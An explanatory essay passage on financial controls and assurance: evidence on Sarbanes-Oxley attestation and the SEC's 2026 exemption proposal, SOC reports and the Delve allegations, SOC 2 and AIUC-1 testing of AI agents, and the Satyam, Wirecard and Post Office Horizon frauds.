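Companies that never restate also report weaknesses, so that figure alone does not tell an investor how useful a warning is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies will restate. Ten of the 50 report a weakness first, and so do 95 of the other 950. An investor who avoids all 105 companies avoids 10 restatements but still faces 40. The risk of restatement is 9.5% among companies that reported a weakness and 4.5% among the rest. On these assumptions, a reported weakness is a useful warning, but a clean report is hardly any reassurance, because the average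 risk is only 5%.

Some of the companies that gave no warning may not have known about their weaknesses, since a broken control is easier to spot once the error has come out. But Rice and Weber also found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise money from outside. A wish to keep investors happy would explain that pattern more readily than ignorance alone.

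Companies have a financial reason to want a clean report. The SEC's proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a 2009 study by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, which looked at companies that had disclosed weaknesses in their controls. When these companies later received a clean opinion on their controls, the return that shareholders demanded fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average. On $200 million of equity, that is about $3 million a year.

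Honest reporting may also bring penalties. Rice, Weber and Wu found that companies that restated their accounts were more likely to be penalised if they had reported control weaknesses beforehand, according to the American Accounting Association's summary. One explanation is that managers who have admitted a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it. Another is that companies with the worst problems were more likely both to admit a weakness and to deserve a penalty. Either way, a finance director looking at this record would see little danger in not reporting a weakness. The researchers wanted stricter enforcement against false control reports, but conceded that this would be hard because the reports depend heavily on judgement.

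Auditors are supposed to counteract these incentives, but they also missed weaknesses. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only when they amended their first reports, after both managers and auditors had missed them.

### What the auditor's report costs

Most of the argument over cost concerns the auditor's attestation report under section 404(b). In a survey the SEC published in 2009, companies put its first-year cost at $759,000, including outside advisers and their own staff. Part of this was a start-up expense, so later years should have cost less.

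Financial executives who answered the same survey named some benefits but judged on balance that the costs were greater, according to a footnote in the SEC's proposal. Elsewhere in the proposal, the SEC cites a 2013 study by Cindy Alexander and colleagues, apparently based on the same survey, for the view that the benefits came to outweigh the costs as companies gained experience. Fewer executives answered the question about net benefits than the other questions. The survey is better evidence of costs falling over time than of whether attestation was worth having.

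Companies publish a single fee for the whole audit, so researchers estimate the cost of attestation by comparing companies that need one with companies that do not. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) did this for companies worth less than $300 million and estimated that attestation added $73,165 a year to the audit fee.

The GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that the median audit fee rose by about $219,000 among 98 companies in the year they lost their exemption from attestation. The agency attributed part of the rise to attestation. It concluded that larger companies pay more to comply with the Act but that smaller ones bear a heavier burden for their size. A fee of $219,000 is 0.4% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 million, while even twice that fee would be less than 0.1% at a company with sales of $500 million.

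These figures leave out indirect costs, which never appear on an invoice. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee that these costs of financial regulation are important and may not depend on a company's size. If so, exempting small companies would not relieve every company that bears them.

### Companies with and without an attestation

In 2010 Congress exempted companies with a public float below $75 million from attestation. Public float is the market value of the shares held by outside investors. A 2012 law exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a float below $700 million and annual revenue below $100 million. All of these companies must still publish their managers' own assessment.

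The SEC's proposal gives recent results for each of its three categories of company. Large accelerated filers generally have a float of at least $700 million, and accelerated filers are the mid-sized companies below them. Most companies in these two groups need an attestation, while non-accelerated filers do not.

| Share of companies | Large accelerated | Accelerated | Non-accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
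| Managers reported ineffective controls, average for 2021–2024 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| Managers reported ineffective controls in all four years | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% |
| Company restated its accounts for a material error, average for 2021–2023 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The restatement figures leave out the newly listed companies with a temporary exemption, which restated more often.

About a quarter of the non-accelerated filers reported ineffective controls four years in a row. Disclosing a weakness evidently does not force a company to fix it. Some small companies may have too few employees to separate duties between people, and their investors may have accepted that.

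Attestation may not be the only reason larger companies have better results, because they also have more money, more accountants and more analysts watching them. Attestation may help when, for example, the auditor finds a weakness in June and the company fixes it before the year-end report. The difference in restatements between accelerated and non-accelerated filers is small, although the non-accelerated group includes many companies with little or no revenue, which have fewer opportunities to make certain errors.

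Restatements are also an awkward measure because they count only the errors that someone finds. If auditors look harder at one group, they may find more errors there and make that group appear worse.

Comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million public float threshold should remove some of the differences in size. Peter Iliev made this kind of comparison in 2010 and concluded that attestation costs small companies more than it benefits them. However, some companies seem to have kept their float just below the threshold in the early years to avoid the rules, so the two groups may differ in how much their managers disliked the idea of a controls audit.

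The 2020 exemption allowed another test because it removed the requirement from companies that had been subject to it. In a 2024 working paper, Jennifer McCallen and colleagues compared these companies with others that still needed an attestation. They found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. This is probably the best recent evidence for a wider exemption, but it concerns companies with revenue below $100 million, and their controls had been audited shortly before the exemption and may take more than a few years to weaken.

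Comparisons of this kind cannot count the frauds that attestation prevented. If a finance director decides against hiding December invoices because an auditor might ask about them, the accounts look the same as if the director had never considered it. Undiscovered frauds also lead to no restatement. Researchers can check whether audited companies as a group have fewer frauds, but large frauds are rare, and one the size of WorldCom's can cost investors more than many small restatements.

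### The proposal to exempt more companies

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have been filing reports for at least five years. The change would exempt about 1,600 companies, roughly 60% of those that now need attestation. The proposal was still not final in early November, according to *Less Is More?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth. The 2020 rules therefore remained in force.

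The SEC concedes that the change would probably make managers' reports on their controls less reliable. It considers this acceptable because all exempt companies, including those already exempt, would make up only about 6.5% of the market's total float. It also expects more companies to list their shares and stay listed if costs fall. Investors would then get audited accounts from companies that might otherwise have remained private.

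The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also cuts other disclosures, would save about $1.9 billion a year. Attestation may be a fairly small part of that. The 1,596 companies would save about $350 million a year in audit fees if each saved the GAO's median of $219,000. The total could be higher, because most of them are larger than the companies in the GAO's sample and would also save on staff and advisers.

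The expected increase in listings is doubtful. In Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*, Representative Ann Wagner asks whether the Act's most burdensome provisions merely discourage companies from going public. Some research supports her, but a 2024 study by Michael Ewens and colleagues, which the SEC cites, found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. Many newly listed companies are already exempt for five years, so the proposal would save them nothing during that time.

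Supporters also point out that fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have an attestation in 2024, which suggests that most managers did not think it worth the price. But the auditor would be checking these managers' own work, and they have little reason to count the benefit to investors in general.

Claims Journal (2011) reported that SEC staff advised against a much smaller change after studying companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. The staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection. Attestation may have become cheaper since then, and auditors now give more attention to controls in ordinary audits. Given the staff's finding, the SEC still has some burden to explain why investors in companies several times larger need less protection.

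Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal as drafted. He argues that Congress meant the exemption for newly listed companies to be temporary, while the SEC would make lighter rules the permanent default for about 81% of companies. He also questions whether Congress authorised the SEC to do this. Other commenters objected to the five-year wait, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, a summary of the public comments. Under that rule, a company worth $100 billion that listed in 2027 could go without an attestation until 2032.

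Suppose the example manufacturer has a float of $1.5 billion and becomes exempt. Its auditors would still have to study its controls for the ordinary audit and tell the managers and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness they found. They would no longer publish an opinion on the company's controls, so shareholders would depend on the managers to disclose the weakness.

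## 1992 to 2026: audit reports on outsourced systems

The example manufacturer's auditors can test its invoice match because the program runs on the company's own computers. If an outside firm calculates the payroll on machines that serve thousands of other customers, the auditors cannot enter test transactions there or check who can change the program. Accountants call a firm that runs systems or processes for other companies a service organisation. Cloud hosts are service organisations, and so was Fujitsu when it ran the Horizon accounting system for the UK Post Office.

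A payroll processor with 2,000 customers hires one auditor to examine its controls, because it could not practically let 2,000 audit teams into its systems every year. It gives the report to all its customers, whose own auditors use it as evidence. If the examination costs $200,000, each customer's share is $100. This saves much work, but the customers' auditors depend on an auditor they did not choose.

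### From SAS 70 to SOC 1 and SOC 2

The AICPA set rules for these reports in 1992, in SAS 70. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the standard applied both to accountants who reported on a service organisation and to those who audited its customers. It let the service organisation choose which controls a report covered, and the organisation's auditor evaluated only those, as the security executive Zeltser explains in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*.

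Demand for SAS 70 audits grew after 2002, because managers who had to assess their controls under section 404 also needed evidence about outsourced systems. Mondaq's *The Death of SAS70 The Birth of SSAE16 Standards* describes these audits as the main source of that evidence. Service organisations also began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified" to customers worried about security, and they could do so after an examination that had barely covered their defences against hackers. A report by the research firm Gartner, quoted in Zeltser's *Cloud Security Beyond SAS 70*, called the practice "deceptive and harmful".

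The international auditing standards board issued its own standard for reports on service organisations, ISAE 3402, in December 2009. The AICPA soon followed with Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) 16, according to ISACA's *Common Myths of Service Organization Controls SOC Reports*. SSAE 16 required the service organisation's managers to state in writing that their description of the controls was accurate. SSAE 18 replaced it in May 2017 and put more emphasis on disclosing the service organisation's own suppliers, as TechTarget's *SAS 70* explains.

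In 2011 the AICPA introduced separate reports for separate purposes, now called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports.

| Report | What it covers | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that are likely to affect customers' published accounts | Customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Customers and others who know enough about the system |
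| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2, without the detailed tests | Anyone |

The manufacturer's auditors need a SOC 1 report to decide whether to rely on the payroll figures. Its managers might ask for a SOC 2 report to check whether the processor protects employees' bank details. For SOC 2, the AICPA publishes trust services criteria under the five headings in the table, so a service organisation can no longer invent its own standard of security, although it can still choose which headings to include.

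Companies continued to speak of certification after the change. Data Center Knowledge noted that they were announcing an "SSAE 16 SOC 2 Certification" that did not exist. Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, was still correcting the mistake in 2026, in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She explained that a SOC 2 report contains a licensed accountant's opinion with the same level of assurance as a financial audit. Customers can learn very little from a badge on a website, because each examination covers different systems and headings.

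### How to read a report

Suppose the payroll processor sends the manufacturer a SOC 1 report for 2025. The auditors first check whether it is Type 1 or Type 2. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results. If the processor wrote a good rule for program changes in September and nobody followed it, a Type 1 report could still be clean. According to Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026), customers' auditors rely on Type 2 reports when they want to do less testing themselves.

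This report is Type 2 and covers the 12 months to 30 September, but the manufacturer's financial year ends on 31 December. For the last three months of the year, the processor would usually send a letter, written by its own managers, stating that its controls had not changed. No auditor tests the letter's claims.

The list of tests includes exceptions, cases where a control did not work. For example, the processor's auditor may have examined 25 program changes and found two without an approval. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if other controls compensated for the failure. A customer who reads only the opinion will not learn of the two changes, even if one of them altered how its employees' tax is calculated.

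Another list sets out the controls the customer must operate itself, such as telling the processor when an employee leaves. The processor's auditor assumes that customers operate these controls and does not check.

Finally, the processor may rent its computers from a cloud host and leave the host's controls out of its own report. The manufacturer's auditors then also need the host's report, which may leave out one of the host's own suppliers. If four such reports each have a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 81%. The reports may also cover different periods, and the manufacturer has no contract with the more distant suppliers that would let it demand a report.

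### A clean report and an unpaid pension contribution

The manufacturer has 2,000 employees who earn $60,000 a year on average, or $120 million in total. Under a new agreement with its union, it must raise its pension contributions from 5% to 8% of wages on 1 January. The processor's program takes the rate from a settings table that each customer maintains, and nobody at the manufacturer updates the rate.

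The program correctly calculates 5% of every employee's wages. Their take-home pay is right, so few employees notice a problem. By the end of the year the manufacturer owes the pension fund $3.6 million that its accounts don't show. This omission is material if its auditors set the threshold at $3 million.

The processor's report is clean, has no exceptions and is correct, because the processor did what its customer had told it to do. The audit trail is also complete, so an auditor can trace the year's pension cost back to each employee and recalculate it at 5%. To find the error, he has to start from the union agreement, which the processor has never seen. The report's list of customers' controls can lead him to the problem, since it should say that customers must check their own contribution rates. He can then ask who at the manufacturer checked the rate.

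### Who chooses the auditor and the scope

The service organisation pays its auditor, as listed companies pay theirs. But the PCAOB inspects the audits of listed companies, while other accounting firms review SOC 2 work under an AICPA programme. Zeltser, who hears complaints about the reports from other heads of security, notes that auditors win repeat business by working quickly and keeping clients satisfied, at the expense of rigour.

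He also points out that the service organisation decides which of its systems the report covers. A firm with a well-run new product and a neglected old one can have only the new one examined. The report will list only the new product, so a customer who uses the old one has to notice that it is missing.

A careful customer can refuse a report like that, which gives the service organisation a reason to pay for a proper one. According to Zeltser, however, many companies came to treat a SOC 2 report as a formality when choosing a supplier. If the purchasing department only asks whether a report exists, the cheapest one will do. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers, suggests that customers ask what the report leaves out, when the tests took place and who performed them. It also suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make a reader suspicious.

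### Automated platforms and the quality of SOC 2 work

Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination. Their tools connect to a company's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the company does not have to send its auditor many screenshots. Some vendors also refer customers to accounting firms and promise a report within weeks or even hours.

In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), experienced SOC auditors warned that these promises pressure accountants to skip work. Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, said of some firms' reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo". A small firm that signs a great many reports can spend little time on each. With five examiners and 1,000 reports a year, for example, it has about ten working hours per report.

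The vendors argued that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more efficient, so more companies can get it. This is plausible, and the critics have a commercial interest because they work for firms that lose business to faster competitors. But cheaper evidence collection does not explain how an accountant could examine the evidence in a few hours.

The dispute became much more serious in March 2026, when an anonymous writer accused a vendor called Delve of faking its customers' compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which cooperative audit firms then signed. The American Bazaar reports that the writer claimed to work for a former customer. Many of the allegations rest on leaked draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another vendor, Captain Compliance, says that there were 494 of these reports and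 that the auditors' conclusions were already filled in.

Delve denied the charges. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not issue reports. In a later statement, Delve said that it does not fake evidence and that independent, licensed audit firms issue the reports. In *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*, its founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, wrote that every compliance platform uses policy templates.

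Templates could explain why reports look alike, since two small software companies on the same cloud host may need much the same controls. They are a weaker explanation for test results written before any test took place, if that happened. The reply that other firms sign the reports may clear Delve of issuing false ones, but it does not show that those firms did the work. An investigator could not settle this from a finished report and would need the auditors' working papers and the dates they obtained the evidence.

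The AICPA responded mainly by reminding accountants of their existing duties. In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warned them about contracts in which a vendor sets the deadline or the examination fee, or supplies most of an auditor's clients. It also warned against marketing that promises a "100% pass rate".

The AICPA then told peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that a single SOC 2 file often does not reveal these problems. Reviewers who see signs of risk may compare about five of a firm's engagements, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The work does not meet professional standards if the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm ignored its clients' particular risks.

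This comparison should catch a firm that copies every report. If a firm copies one report in five and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting at least two copies to compare is only about 26%. A reviewer who picks the fastest engagements should have a better chance. The programme does not cover accountants who have not enrolled in peer review or signatories who have no licence. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, so it is up to the states to stop them.

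Nobody seems to have measured how many SOC 2 reports are unsound. Pawlicki says most service organisations hire credible firms, and the lawyers also suspect that fake reports are not the norm. Neither gives a figure, and the AICPA has an interest in the reputation of a service it created. Until someone publishes the results of the peer reviews, a customer has more reason to trust a report that describes its supplier's particular systems and tests than to trust SOC 2 reports in general.

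### What a SOC 2 report covers at an AI provider

AI providers also obtain SOC 2 reports. Fieldguide (2026) sells audit firms AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence, and it has a Type 2 report. Such a report can cover who has access to customers' documents, how the provider approves software changes and whether the service stays available.

A clean report on those subjects gives no assurance about the model's answers. Suppose the manufacturer uses an AI service to sort $20 million of repair bills, and the model wrongly records 5% of that amount as new equipment. Reported profit is then too high by up to $1 million, even though the provider's passwords, backups and release approvals all work. A report that includes processing integrity is more relevant, because it covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately. But the auditor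 examines the provider's controls, and may confirm that its staff review the error rate every month without giving an opinion on whether 5% is acceptable.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria with "points of focus" on monitoring models, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and automated decisions. The criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). Points of focus help an auditor apply the criteria but are not separate requirements. Even an auditor who uses them will mostly be checking how the provider supervises its model.

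A separate standard, AIUC-1, tests behaviour more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 and sells both certificates and insurance for AI agents. AIUC puts thousands of hostile prompts to an agent, while an accredited audit firm reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), itself an accredited firm. The tests then continue every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm to gain accreditation. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

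Most of this information comes from companies that sell or hold the certificates. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent strictly, but a company that sells certificates also has a reason to award them. Even a strict test can miss rare failures. If an agent fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 3,000 prompts drawn from the same range has a 74% chance of missing the problem.

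Combining the two examinations makes sense for the same reason that benchmarking an invoice match does. The behavioural test provides a baseline, and the SOC 2 work on program changes shows whether the provider has replaced or altered the agent since. The combination is weaker for an agent than for an invoice match, because an agent may give different answers to the same prompt. Many providers also rent their model from another company. If the SOC 2 report leaves that company out, its changes to the model may not appear in the provider's records.

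## 1999 to 2026: false records at Satyam, Wirecard and the Post Office

People trusted the detailed computer records at Satyam in India, Wirecard in Germany and the UK Post Office, but the records were wrong. Satyam's managers invented sales and cash. Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion that turned out to be missing. The Post Office believed a faulty accounting system and used its figures to prosecute honest people.

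### Satyam's hidden invoices

Satyam Computer Services, an IT company in Hyderabad, had more than 50,000 employees and shares listed in New York. Its finance staff normally prepared bills from project records, and an invoice management system turned the bills into invoices and passed them to the ledger. For urgent bills, staff could load spreadsheet data directly into the invoice system, but only with an administrator's login.

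In its complaint against Satyam, the SEC (2011) describes how senior managers gave certain employees a "super user" login to enter false invoices. The ledger counted these invoices as revenue, but the heads of the company's business units could not see them. Unit heads would have known that their staff had not done the work, or had never dealt with the customer.

The SEC counted 6,603 of these invoices, worth $1.12 billion, or about 15% of the revenue that Satyam reported between April 2003 and September 2008. After investigating the auditors, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) gave a figure of 7,561 for the same period in its 2018 order, *In the matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*. The SEC counted invoices that reached the ledger, while SEBI counted invoices hidden in the invoice system, so some of the extra 958 may never have reached the ledger.

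Both regulators list another 27 false invoices, worth $58.2 million, which employees entered without the super-user login. These averaged more than $2 million each, compared with about $170,000 for the other false invoices, and the order describes the customers as non-existent. Stricter control of the login would have made the fraud harder but would not have stopped it.

Customers do not pay false invoices, so the managers also had to fake the cash receipts. They forged bank statements and deposit records, and by 30 September 2008 almost none of the reported cash was real, according to the SEC.

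| Satyam's money | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Current account at the Bank of Baroda, New York | $379.6 million | $10.8 million |
| Fixed deposits at other banks, with interest | $784.6 million | $2.1 million |

SEBI's rupee figures for the New York account show the same proportion of real money, just under 3%. The regulators' figures agree for this account, though their invoice counts differ.

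### What Satyam's auditors accepted

Auditors from the Price Waterhouse firms in India could have discovered that the cash was missing by writing directly to the banks. The PCAOB (2011) found that they instead relied on Satyam's managers to send the requests and return the replies, contrary to their own audit plan. The New York branch of the Bank of Baroda later told SEBI that it had never received a request from the auditors. Satyam's managers could supply the replies themselves, whereas Equity Funding's officers had needed a false bank in Chicago to intercept such a letter.

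The auditors told SEBI that banks often did not reply and that they had inspected the deposit receipts, which looked genuine. They had also compared the company's books with its monthly bank statements. SEBI replied that all these documents came from Satyam. The match between them therefore added little evidence. The audit firm's own manual warned that clients might manipulate bank confirmations if the auditor did not control them. Cash and deposits were about 70% of Satyam's assets by then, so they probably needed a direct check more than anything else.

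The auditors also had chances to detect the fraud through the invoices. SEBI accepted that nobody could tell a false invoice from a genuine one by its appearance, since the same system produced both. But according to the auditors' own submission, the 7,561 false invoices were among 74,625 that staff had loaded from spreadsheets. A random sample of 30 from that group would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one false invoice. The auditors would then have had to ask the customer about it to find out that it was false. The auditors said they had written to a sample of customers every year until 2008, when they stopped because so few had replied.

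Someone could also have compared the ledger with the invoices that the business units could see. In the last quarter before the fraud came out, Satyam reported revenue of $652 million, of which $134 million was false. The invoices visible to the unit heads added up to only about $518 million. SEBI alleged that internal auditors had noticed mismatches between the invoice system and the ledger. Price Waterhouse replied that there was no evidence it had received their reports.

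As at WorldCom, an access test might have produced a clean result, because senior managers had authorised the employees who used the super-user login.

None of these checks exposed the fraud. In December 2008 Satyam's chairman, Ramalinga Raju, tried to have the company buy two businesses that he and his brother controlled. He later said he had hoped to replace fictitious assets with real ones. Investors objected, the share price fell by more than half, and Satyam abandoned the purchase within a day. On 23 December an independent director forwarded a message describing the fraud to an audit partner, and according to SEBI's charges the auditors took no action. Raju confessed on 7 January 2009.

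The PCAOB and the SEC fined the Indian firms a total of $7.5 million. The PCAOB had found that weak handling of bank confirmations was a general practice across the firms. Price Waterhouse stressed that neither US order had found intentional wrongdoing by its staff, according to Business Standard's *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case*. SEBI barred the firms for two years from auditing listed Indian companies, but an appeals tribunal set the ban aside in 2019.

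### Wirecard's trust accounts

Wirecard processed card payments and was in Germany's main share index, the DAX 30. In some countries it worked through partner companies, which were supposed to process payments for merchants that Wirecard had referred to them. Wirecard recorded the merchants' fees as revenue and the partners' commission as a cost, and the partners owed it the difference.

The *Financial Times* questioned whether this business was real, and in October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG (2020) found that Wirecard's books showed most of the partners' money going into trust accounts as security against losses on the card payments. The trustee confirmed the total in the accounts every quarter without listing any payments. Wirecard's accountants then made a single entry to bring the ledger up to that total.

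Wirecard copied the balances in its ledger from the trustee's confirmations. For example, if the ledger showed €700 million and the trustee confirmed €760 million, the accountants would add €60 million to the ledger. There could therefore hardly have been a discrepancy between the ledger and the confirmed balances, and KPMG found none.

For 2016 to 2018, the books showed about €1 billion paid into the trust accounts, and KPMG received no bank statements for any of it. KPMG could verify only the €85 million, about 8% of the total, that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank.

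The evidence for the revenue also came from the partners. Wirecard's staff reportedly compared each partner's statement with figures from the partner's own payment system and accepted differences of up to 5%. They kept screenshots as evidence. KPMG saw no sign that anyone had analysed individual transactions, and it could not analyse them itself because the partners did not provide the data.

Wirecard moved the partner business to its own platform in 2019 and gave KPMG more than 200 million records for December of that year. KPMG's interim analysis found no material difference from the accounts and no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic, but KPMG warned that the analysis was unfinished and drew no conclusions about other periods. In September 2026 the judge presiding over the criminal trial in Munich said that the court had found no indication that the partner business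 existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). If he is right, the records described trade that never took place.

### Asking the bank

The trustee was an outsider, but it did not hold the money. It was supposed to have deposited the money at a bank, so only the bank could confirm whether it was there.

Late in 2019 a new trustee took over, and Wirecard told KPMG that the balances had moved to two other banks. KPMG received electronic copies of statements, which did not mention Wirecard. When KPMG visited one of the banks on 4 March 2020, a branch employee said that the money was held for Wirecard. Scanned confirmations to the same effect followed in mid-March.

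KPMG still did not accept this. It wanted confirmation directly from the department at each bank that handled such requests, but the pandemic delayed the replies. Even after a visit in person, the source of the confirmations mattered more than their number, because a branch employee can be mistaken or bribed and a scan can be forged.

KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard presented this lack of evidence as reassurance in two statements. On the morning of 28 April, before the report was public, it announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that there was no incriminating evidence of false accounts. A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), it claimed that the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the trustee's confirmations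 among the documents.

Wirecard had to admit on 18 June that €1.9 billion was missing, and it collapsed a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that all the financial documents for the trust accounts were forged and puts shareholders' losses at €24 billion.

Ernst & Young (EY) had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. In 2023 APAS, the German audit regulator, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. EY helped expose the missing money by insisting on better evidence for the 2019 accounts, but it could have asked the bank the same direct question in 2016.

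Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies the charges. He maintains that the partner business was real and that others diverted its profits without his knowledge. The court has said it sees no evidence of that diversion either. A verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### A pouch of cash that Horizon counted four times

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon used each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the shortfall. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

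One of Horizon's bugs is named after Dalmellington, a town in Scotland. In October 2015 a subpostmaster there took a pouch containing £8,000 to a small outreach branch and scanned its barcode. The screen did not advance when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. After four entries it showed that she had received £32,000, which made her appear to be £24,000 short.

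An auditor who traced the £32,000 back would have found four receipts, all under her user name. The repeated barcode would have been the only sign that something was wrong. The program could have rejected a barcode it had already accepted, much as a program can reject a duplicate invoice.

Fujitsu investigated and found 112 similar cases at 88 branches over about five years. Of these, 108 had been corrected at the time. The Post Office could cite those corrections as proof that its other checks worked. But a subpostmaster whose case was not corrected would have had to explain the loss of money that had never existed.

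### Who else could change the accounts

For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if someone in the branch had entered it. After Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, gave evidence about this, Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their own evidence.

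Support staff need some access of this kind to repair damaged data, and its existence does not prove that anyone misused it. But it made a user name in the accounts weaker evidence than the Post Office had claimed. Until July 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts showed when someone signed in and out, but not what they did in between.

EY also audited the Post Office and had warned its directors about these controls in 2011. EY had trouble finding evidence that changes to the programs had been authorised and tested, and it found that some people had more privileged access than they should. Auditors of US-listed companies test the same general IT controls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

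The warning concerned the Post Office's published accounts, in which an error of £24,000 would be far too small to be material, although a debt of that size could bankrupt a subpostmaster. Even a thorough audit of Fujitsu as a service organisation would have produced a report for the Post Office and its auditors, not for the people the Post Office was prosecuting.

### The presumption that computers work

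Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed this rule in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, as the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended in 1997. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

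The old rule was a nuisance in cases where nobody seriously doubted the machine, and proving that every part of a large system worked is nearly impossible. The presumption seems fair when the accused can find evidence of a fault, for example by comparing a phone bill with their own notes. In the Horizon cases, most of that evidence belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had the same difficulty in a civil case, when the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He had repeatedly called its helpline about unexplained shortfalls, and he argued in court, without a lawyer, that the shortfalls were not real. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt.

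Fujitsu kept a fuller record of each branch's transactions, which might have helped. Only the Post Office could request it, and its contract allowed 720 requests a year for a network of more than 11,000 branches. In disputes, the Post Office often relied on summary data instead. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to obtain the fuller record in many of the cases and for failing to disclose what it knew about the system's faults.

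Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, examined a 2012 case in which a branch appeared to have cancelled a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. The subpostmaster denied doing so, and Horizon had generated the reversal automatically after a connection failed. Rose wrote that neither the usual data nor the fuller audit data made such automatic corrections clear.

### How the subpostmasters proved it

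Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office as a group. With lawyers, an expert witness and court orders for disclosure, they obtained Fujitsu's internal fault reports, which no individual defendant had been able to get. These reports were more useful than the branch accounts because they recorded what engineers had known about the software. Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

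Fraser concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". Its 2010 replacement was better but still had significant faults. His judgment did not establish the cause of every shortfall, and some subpostmasters or their assistants may have taken money. But because Horizon could produce false losses, a shortfall it reported was not enough to prove theft. In 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, without requiring individual appeals.

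The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted on Horizon evidence and found that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to take their own lives. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained that its data were always accurate. He left a detailed account of who was responsible to a later volume.

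The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Restoring the old rule in full would revive its problems. A narrower change would require the party relying on a disputed record to disclose the system's known faults, change records and log of privileged access. Such disclosure would have helped Castleton more than a general right to argue that computers make mistakes.

### Three ways a log can fail

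Wirecard's accountants accurately recorded the trust account balances that the trustee had confirmed, but those balances were false. Better protection against tampering would only have preserved the false balances, and evidence from the banks was needed to correct them.

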